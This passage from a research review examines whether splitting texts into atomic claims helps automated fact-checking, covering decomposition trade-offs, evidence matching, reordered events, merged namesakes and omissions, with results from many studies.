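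When a model reviewed the claims for these errors and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's method rose from 57.9 to 67.0 on FELM and from 49.9 to 56.7 on BingChat. With VeriScore's method, it rose by only one point on each. The review prompt also allowed the model to leave a text unsplit, so some of the improvement may come from splitting fewer texts rather than from splitting them better.

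### Easier claims and added noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. A checker judges a short claim more accurately than a long text, but splitting introduces errors of its own, and every additional search can return misleading results. In simplified notation:

accuracy on the whole text = *A*(text) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy after splitting = *A*(claim) × (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the checker's accuracy without such noise, *e* is the error from one search, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and all the searches. If *e* is 5%, a weak checker that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on claims gains from splitting if *E* is below about 29%. For a strong checker with accuracies of 80% and 88%, *E* must be below about 14%. This fits the tendency for splitting to help weaker checkers more.

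The formula is an explanation after the fact, since Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*. It also equates accuracy on one claim with accuracy on the whole text, so it leaves out how the checker's errors accumulate over many claims.

Their most detailed test supports the general idea. They joined single-sentence claims from BingChat into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o divide each text into a fixed number of claims. Splitting single sentences into nine claims lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, F1 peaked when there were no more claims than sentences. By that standard, the usual practice of extracting several claims from each sentence divides texts too finely.

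The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single facts into claims containing two, four or more facts. With retrieved evidence, one checker was most confident about claims with one fact, and another about claims with four. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities that the checker assigns to "true" and "false".

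The researchers then trained a small model to keep splitting a claim only when this would make the checker more confident. On claims from the search assistant Perplexity that contained two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT's claims, the checker often became more confident without becoming more accurate. A system that adjusts its claims until the checker reports high confidence can therefore still end up with wrong verdicts.

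Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried this method on BingChat, and it produced fewer than two claims per answer. MiniCheck then accepted 94% of the accurate answers but rejected only 8% of the inaccurate ones. They also trained their own splitter, rewarding it for correct final verdicts and well-formed claims. It produced about 31 claims per answer, and MiniCheck rejected half of the inaccurate answers while accepting 61% of the accurate ones.

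The new splitter has a balanced accuracy of 55.5, against 50.9 for the method that barely splits, although the different checkers may account for part of the gap. The order reverses on F1, where the new splitter scores 59.2 and the other method 67.6. Calling everything supported would give an F1 of 68.9, higher than either method.

Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter for MiniCheck and tested it on the same two sets as Hu and colleagues. They did not test unsplit answers, so their scores can only be compared roughly with Hu and colleagues' scores for whole answers. Even with this training, splitting brought no gain on the short answers in FELM (56.4, against 56.8 for whole answers) and a small gain on the long answers in BingChat (55.5, against 52.2).

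### Matching the evidence to the claim

Splitting a text into claims might help less than expected because checkers receive evidence about the whole text when they need evidence about a single part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. The dataset, PHEMEPlus, links each rumour to news articles from the days around the event. GPT-3.5 divided 399 complex rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Annotators then labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences that justified the label.

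The model Qwen3-14B then judged each whole rumour as true or false, with different additional material in the prompt:

| Material besides the rumour | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| All the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, each with its matching evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its matching evidence | 0.627 |

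Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only if each sub-claim has its own matching evidence. They base this on the gain of 0.06 in the last row, where the prompt also told the model whether each sub-claim was true. Without those verdicts, splitting with matching evidence led to a slightly lower score than not splitting. The experiment therefore shows that matching evidence and correct verdicts help when given together, but a working system has to produce the verdicts itself.

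When Qwen predicted the verdicts on the sub-claims, the score with matching evidence was 0.596, compared with 0.564 for unsplit rumours. But repeated runs varied by about as much as this difference, and people had still selected the evidence. When the evidence was repeated, adding predicted verdicts lowered the score from 0.581 to 0.434. Wrong verdicts on sub-claims can evidently mislead a model that would have done better without them.

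Akhter and colleagues had neither matching evidence nor verdicts for the sub-claims in two other collections. F1 fell by 0.07 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and supplies several sources per claim, and by a negligible 0.01 on COVID-Fact. The same arrangement had raised F1 slightly on PHEMEPlus, so unmatched evidence does not always lower the score.

They also argue that a checker which abstains on doubtful sub-claims does less damage than one that guesses. A second checker left 35% of the sub-claims unverified, compared with Qwen's 16%, and was clearly worse at labeling them. Yet with matching evidence, its labels led to nearly the same final score, 0.584. Abstaining may have limited the harm, but this checker's results varied too much between runs to be strong evidence. It also recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, so it would be of little use to an editor looking for errors.

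### Returning to the whole claim

A different remedy is to check the parts and then recheck the whole. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, start from a rigid split based on the journalist's questions of who, what, when, where, why and how. A model searches for evidence on each question that applies to a claim.

A false claim can appear supported when the answers to these questions come from articles about different events. For example, one article might confirm that Sabalenka won the Australian Open final in Melbourne, and another might describe a match played there on January 20, 2024. Together, they would appear to support every part of the claim that she won the final in Melbourne on January 20, although the final took place a week later.

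This kind of splitting lowered accuracy on FEVER, a collection of short claims, most of which need only one sentence of evidence. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 88.2% to 64.6%. Dey and Collomosse then added a step in which the model compares the evidence with the full claim and revises its verdict if a passage clearly supports or contradicts it. This raised accuracy to 78.7% for Gemma2-9B and 84.5% for Qwen3-4B. Across all combinations of model and dataset where splitting had lowered accuracy, the step recovered about half of the loss.

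A system that is less accurate than a direct verdict can still be useful if its evidence is better. Dey and Collomosse measured how often the passage cited for a "supported" verdict implies the claim. On one set of claims with evidence from several sources, Llama 3.1 8B judged 67.4% correctly when asked directly, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited adequate evidence. With splitting and the second look, accuracy dropped to 53.8% and the share with adequate evidence rose to 68.1%. Another language model judged whether the evidence was adequate, though it agreed well with human labels where these existed. The lower accuracy might be acceptable to someone who plans to read the cited passage, but not to someone who sees only the verdict.

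Dey and Collomosse also tried ordinary atomic claims in place of the fixed questions. Compared with direct verdicts, accuracy rose in four cases and fell in four, with an average change of 0.3 points. The large losses therefore came from making claims fit the fixed questions rather than from splitting the text into claims.

### Giving the checker the claim and its context

Decontextualisation works against splitting because it adds other facts back to a claim that splitting had isolated. A wrong addition can make a correct claim false. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, a text wrongly places the film director Quentin Tarantino in the 1930s, so decontextualisation turns the vague "He was a director" into the false "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director".

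Decontextualising each sentence before splitting it causes a different problem, because the added background becomes separate claims. "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" can then appear once for every sentence about him, and each repetition raises the share of true claims.

Their answer, DnDScore, separates the fact from its context. The checker receives the short claim, the longer version and the source document. It judges only the short claim and uses the longer version to understand what that claim refers to. In the match report, it would judge only whether the final took place at Rod Laver Arena, so it would mark that claim as supported even if the longer version repeated the wrong date.

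The scores depend considerably on when the system rewrites the text and what the checker sees. On the biographies mentioned in the first section, an average of 46% of claims were supported when the system rewrote claims after splitting. The average rose to 62% when the system rewrote sentences before splitting them and the checker saw the rewritten sentence as context. Removing repeated and uninformative claims lowered the average only from 62% to 59%, so those claims explain little of the rise.

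The higher score is not necessarily more accurate, because Wanner and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with human labels. The context may have helped the checker interpret the claims, or it may only have made the checker more likely to accept them. Their checker was a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and in the Japanese benchmark described earlier, small models given the answer surrounding a claim labeled nearly everything as supported. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the additional accepted claims are true.

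### News systems that use both levels

Some news-checking systems split an article into claims but still give one verdict on the whole article. What their scores mean depends on how they get from the claims to that verdict.

In *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one language-model agent examines an article's style and another checks its plausibility as an expert on the subject. Other agents extract a core claim and several supporting claims, and label each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Two agents then debate whether the article is real until a judge agent has enough information to decide. The system has no fixed rule for reaching the verdict, so a refuted claim is one argument among several and the judge can overrule it.

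Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the system one at a time and tested what remained on GossipCop, the collection of celebrity news used in the false-alarm study above. Without claim checking, F1 fell from 61.2 to 60.5 with DeepSeek-V3, although accuracy rose slightly. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, F1 fell from 59.1 to 55.2. Removing web search lowered F1 more, by 3.1 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 6.6 with Qwen3-32B.

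Claim checking may have contributed little because the available evidence was limited. The web search left out news sites to avoid finding copies of the same story, but those sites are where a reader would look to confirm a celebrity breakup. Wu and colleagues do not report how accurate the claim verdicts were, so their results can't show whether verdicts on single claims or on whole articles were more reliable.

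Duong and Do (2026), in *Social news factuality verification using large language models*, apply the strict rule. They collected 723 Vietnamese news items from social media and grouped them with reports on the same events from established outlets. GPT-4 extracted the claims from each item and compared them with the reports in its group. The system reached an F1 of 88.9% on claims and 92.1% on items. When GPT-4 judged whole items given the same reports, F1 was 69.8%.

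The items score higher than the claims, even though errors accumulate under the strict rule. This makes sense if F1 measures how well the system finds false material. The false items contain about two false claims each, so the system has more than one chance to reject them. The items are also short, with fewer than five claims on average, and the system wrongly rejected only about 2% of true claims. On this reading, and with the mix of items in the full dataset, the system rejected about 7% of the accurate items, while GPT-4 rejected about 47% of them when it judged them whole.

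This is by far the largest advantage for splitting in any of these comparisons, and it comes from real news. It also shows that claims don't always need individually matched evidence, because GPT-4 used the same group of reports for every claim in an item. However, GPT-4 judged each claim separately, while Qwen in the PHEMEPlus test was given all the claims in one prompt.

However, the comparison favors the split version. Annotators labeled the claims and then derived each item's label by the same strict rule the system uses. They also marked a claim false if the established reports did not support it, the same check GPT-4 made for each claim. A model that judges a whole item may reject it for an exaggerated headline or a dubious opinion, which these labels ignore. Duong and Do also name a prompting method called HiSS for their whole-item test, and they describe it as having the model break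 a complex claim into smaller ones, so that test may have involved some splitting too.

The system can only check the claims it extracts. In a sample of 200 items, GPT-4 found 87.5% of the claims that human annotators had listed. Missing facts were the most common extraction error, at 42%, and were typically secondary details such as dates and numbers. If the splitter had left January 20 out of its list for the match report, even a perfect checker would have approved the report.

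## Articles that mislead although every claim is true

Here is an invented news story about a protest, with the events in the order in which they happened:

> Marchers reached Harbour Square at noon. Police fired tear gas into the crowd. Marchers threw bottles at the officers. Eleven marchers and two officers went to hospital.

In another version, the second and third sentences have changed places:

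> Marchers reached Harbour Square at noon. Marchers threw bottles at the officers. Police fired tear gas into the crowd. Eleven marchers and two officers went to hospital.

Readers of the first version will think that the police started the violence, and readers of the second will blame the marchers. Both versions split into the same claims, and every claim is true, so even a checker that never makes a mistake will rate both accurate under the strict rule.

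### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test for this type of error, called MontageLie after the film technique of rearranging scenes to create a new meaning. The test starts with 1,303 source texts, each paired with a correct summary. About half the sources are literary works and half are transcripts of television series. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

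GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time. Its instructions were to treat each new event as happening after the earlier ones and not to add phrases such as "next". In one original summary, Mike is violent towards Amy before they break up and she goes out with John. In the reordered version, her going out with John seems to provoke the violence.

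The researchers measured how far each list was out of order:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

The shuffle degree is the share of event pairs whose order is reversed, so a complete reversal scores 1. The test has four levels of difficulty: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). The protest story has four events, and one of its six pairs is reversed, which gives a shuffle degree of 0.17. A reordering that shifts the blame can therefore be almost as slight as those at the extreme level.

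Every judge received the source text and scored how well each summary agreed with it. AUC-ROC here is the probability that a correct summary scores higher than a reordered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in three of the four rows below. The fourth row, AlignScore, uses a smaller trained model that checks one sentence at a time.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
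| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| FActScore (separate claims) | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore (separate sentences) | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| DoveScore (claims and their order) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore is practically at chance in telling a correct summary from its reordered version, because it measures the share of facts that the source supports, and both versions contain the same facts. A better checker would not help, since even a perfect one would give both versions the same score.

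A judge that reads the whole text can see the order of events, but GPT-4o-mini still did poorly. One reason may be the prompt, which covered unsupported statements and factual errors but not order. Read literally, it allows a reordered summary to get full marks, since the source supports each statement in it. The judge also had to give a score from 1 to 5, so many pairs probably tied, which pulls the result towards 50. It also had to work out the true order from thousands of words of dialogue or narrative.

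Model size mattered too. The smallest Qwen3 model averaged 50.9, and the largest one tested averaged 63.5. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones could do much better, especially with a prompt that mentions order.

### Checking the order as well

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. A model splits the text into events and descriptive facts, such as octopuses having three hearts, and checks each against the source. It then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text. The score is:

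DoveScore = *a* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *a*) × *D*

Here *E* is the share of events that the source supports, *D* is the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and *a* is the proportion of all facts that are events. *O* is 1 minus the shuffle degree.

Every event in the reordered protest story is supported, so its score is 1 × 0.83 = 0.83. Swapping any other two neighbouring events would lower the score by the same amount. The formula counts how many pairs are in the wrong order and gives no extra weight to the pair that determines who attacked first.

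DoveScore beats FActScore by 14.8 points on average, but it beats GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the whole text by only one point. At the extreme level, which is closest to the protest story, it does slightly worse than whole-text judging. The test also favors DoveScore, because *O* uses the same measure the researchers used to shuffle the events. They did not try a whole-text prompt that asks about order, which would have shown whether splitting the text was necessary.

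Checking news would probably be harder than checking these stories, because a judge in MontageLie always has a source that contains the whole plot. Someone checking the protest story would first have to find evidence of when each event happened, perhaps by comparing several witnesses' accounts. News articles also often begin with the latest development and give the background later, so the order of the sentences may differ from the order of events the writer means. DoveScore partly allows for this, since its model can use words such as "earlier" when it sorts the events.

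### One biography, two people

True claims can also combine into a false account if they are about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta. The biography combines a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with an American football coach's death year, 1970. The man it describes never existed, but it has a FActScore of 100% and passes the strict rule because the Wikipedia pages on the two Dick Hanleys together support every claim.

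Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. Their revised score, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, picks the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. If a biography presents facts about different people as if they were about one person, some of those facts fail the check.

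Human raters scored 100 biographies by each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts describe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama does better than Tulu on the original score but worse on the revised one. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate but mixed up the people. ChatGPT usually wrote about each person separately.

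The revised score lowered Llama's result by 16.4 points when human raters applied it, but by only 8.9 points when it was computed automatically, so the automatic version apparently missed nearly half of the problem. These models are old, and newer ones may confuse namesakes less often. But any method that checks each claim against all available sources would still pass a biography that merges people with the same name.

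### Can better rewriting catch these errors?

Perhaps these texts pass only because the claims are badly written. If decontextualisation added the relevant times, causes and identities, some claims would become false and the texts would fail the strict rule.

Rewriting claims to identify their subject works fairly well for the biography of Dick Hanley, which presents two men as one. A rewriter who relies on the biography would produce "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", which is false. But a rewriter who looks up the date of death might add "the American football coach" instead, which would make the claim true and hide the biography's error.

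For the strict rule to reject the protest story, the rewriter would have to produce a false claim such as "Police fired tear gas into the crowd after marchers had thrown bottles at them." However, the story never says "after", and Choi and colleagues define decontextualisation as preserving what a sentence states, not what it implies, so a rewriter who follows their definition should leave the word out. Looking up the times would not help either. "Police fired tear gas at 12:20" and "Marchers threw bottles at 12:30" would both be true, and a checker that assesses each claim separately would pass both.

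Adding claims about order also raises the chance of rejecting a wholly true story. A story with 15 events needs 14 more claims to state the order of each consecutive pair. If errors are independent and order claims are no harder to check than the others, that chance would rise from 31% to 51% at GPT-4o's false-alarm rate in the Brandeis experiment without search.

The objection is therefore right that suitable claims could expose both errors. But to write them, someone has to read the whole article and work out what it conveys, and splitting the article into claims was supposed to make that unnecessary.

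Causes are easier to check when the text states them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so the sentence would pass if a splitter dropped "because". If the splitter kept it, a checker could use the method in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which tests whether two events have the same relation, such as causing, enabling or preventing, in the claim and in the evidence. In the protest story, though, the text doesn't state the cause, and the reader infers it.

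### What readers infer

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, explain why readers infer more than a text states. Their example is a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn and decided to leave her. In logic, "and" means only that both parts are true. Readers usually also infer that the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. If John made his decision before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both parts are true.

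In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that splitting a text into claims may not preserve what readers infer from it, even if it preserves the text's truth. They found no accepted criterion for whether splitting preserves truth. They also note that decontextualisation clarifies what words refer to but may leave open the period, population or measure that a claim covers. For example, "Unemployment is falling" can be true over a year and false over the last quarter.

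Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, then checking those inferences too. The claim's score falls as more of them fail. For the reordered protest story, the list should include the inference that the police were responding to the bottles. They did not test the idea, and they acknowledge that a model may list irrelevant inferences. An accurate article could then fail because of an inference few readers would make.

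True statements can mislead models as well as people. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models had answered correctly without help and added true information that did not apply to the question. In 29% of cases on average, the models then chose the wrong answer that this information suggested. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, did so in 73% of cases, which raised the average a lot; the other five did so in between 16% and 26%. False information that seemed to apply misled the models more often, in 75% of cases. A model that judges a whole article may therefore sometimes draw the same wrong conclusion as a human reader and fail to notice that the article is misleading.

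### What an article leaves out

An article can also mislead by omitting a fact. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives the example of a politician who boasts that unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years and presents this as proof that the government's policies work. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work, and many people who have given up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

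Tang and colleagues built a system called TRACER to detect such half-truths by reviewing the verdict of an ordinary fact-checker. It separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out, infers the speaker's intended message, and checks whether the omitted evidence undermines that message. For example, the fact-checker rated as true a claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy", but TRACER changed the verdict to half-true because electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president.

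The test of TRACER used 2,000 claims from PolitiFact, of which 406 were half-true. The claim-splitting method HiSS recognised 37.9% of the half-truths on its own and 66.8% with TRACER. Adding TRACER produced about 117 more correct "half-true" labels and about 87 more wrong ones, as calculated from the published rates.

With a prompt that asked it to reason step by step but didn't require it to split the claim, the model recognised 63.8% of the half-truths, even without TRACER. This is only weak evidence against splitting, because HiSS used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the step-by-step prompt used GPT-4o-mini. The step-by-step prompt's "half-true" labels were also right less often than those from HiSS, at 45% compared with 54%.

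Some of these half-truths contain errors. Tang and colleagues combined two PolitiFact ratings, "Mostly True" and "Half True", into their "half-true" category, and in the version of the scale that DeVerna and colleagues gave their models, "Half true" covers statements that are only partially accurate. On that scale, a statement is "True" only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing, which is already a higher standard than the strict rule. Tang and colleagues also took their evidence from PolitiFact's articles, so professional fact-checkers had already found the missing facts.

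Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied omission in news previews, the headlines and images that people see on social media. Their 6,000 previews are all factually correct, but half give a different impression from the full article. For example, a preview might present immigration raids as a crackdown on lawbreakers when the article is about public concern that the raids affect ordinary immigrants. The models received the full article along with each preview:

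| Model | Misleading previews missed | Fair previews flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 24% | 19% |
| OMGuard (trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B) | 12% | 16% |

The "Thinking" models reason before they answer. Reasoning made the small model more likely to flag any preview, misleading or not, while the large one raised more false alarms without catching more misleading previews. Li and colleagues trained OMGuard for the task. It first writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and from the full article, then compares the two, which is similar to what Chan and colleagues proposed. A version trained only on the correct labels had an overall accuracy of 84%, compared with 86% for OMGuard, but it missed 25% of the misleading previews.

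These previews are probably easier to judge than typical ones. Two other language models assigned the labels, and Li and colleagues kept only the previews on which both agreed. The article given to the judge also always contained the missing information.

Models are much worse at noticing missing facts than wrong ones, even when they have a complete source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using medical notes and transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often a model acting as judge scored a flawed note lower than its correct version. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when facts had been left out.

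Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one appeared in the note did help. This method splits the source into claims instead of the text under review. One version flagged only 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 37%, with 6.2% false alarms.

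A newsroom could do the same with a reporter's notes or with other outlets' coverage of an event. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector that compares a news article with related material and writes out the missing fact. But a story that a model wrote from a one-line prompt, as in the Brandeis experiment, has no notes to compare it with, and an obscure local event may have no other coverage.
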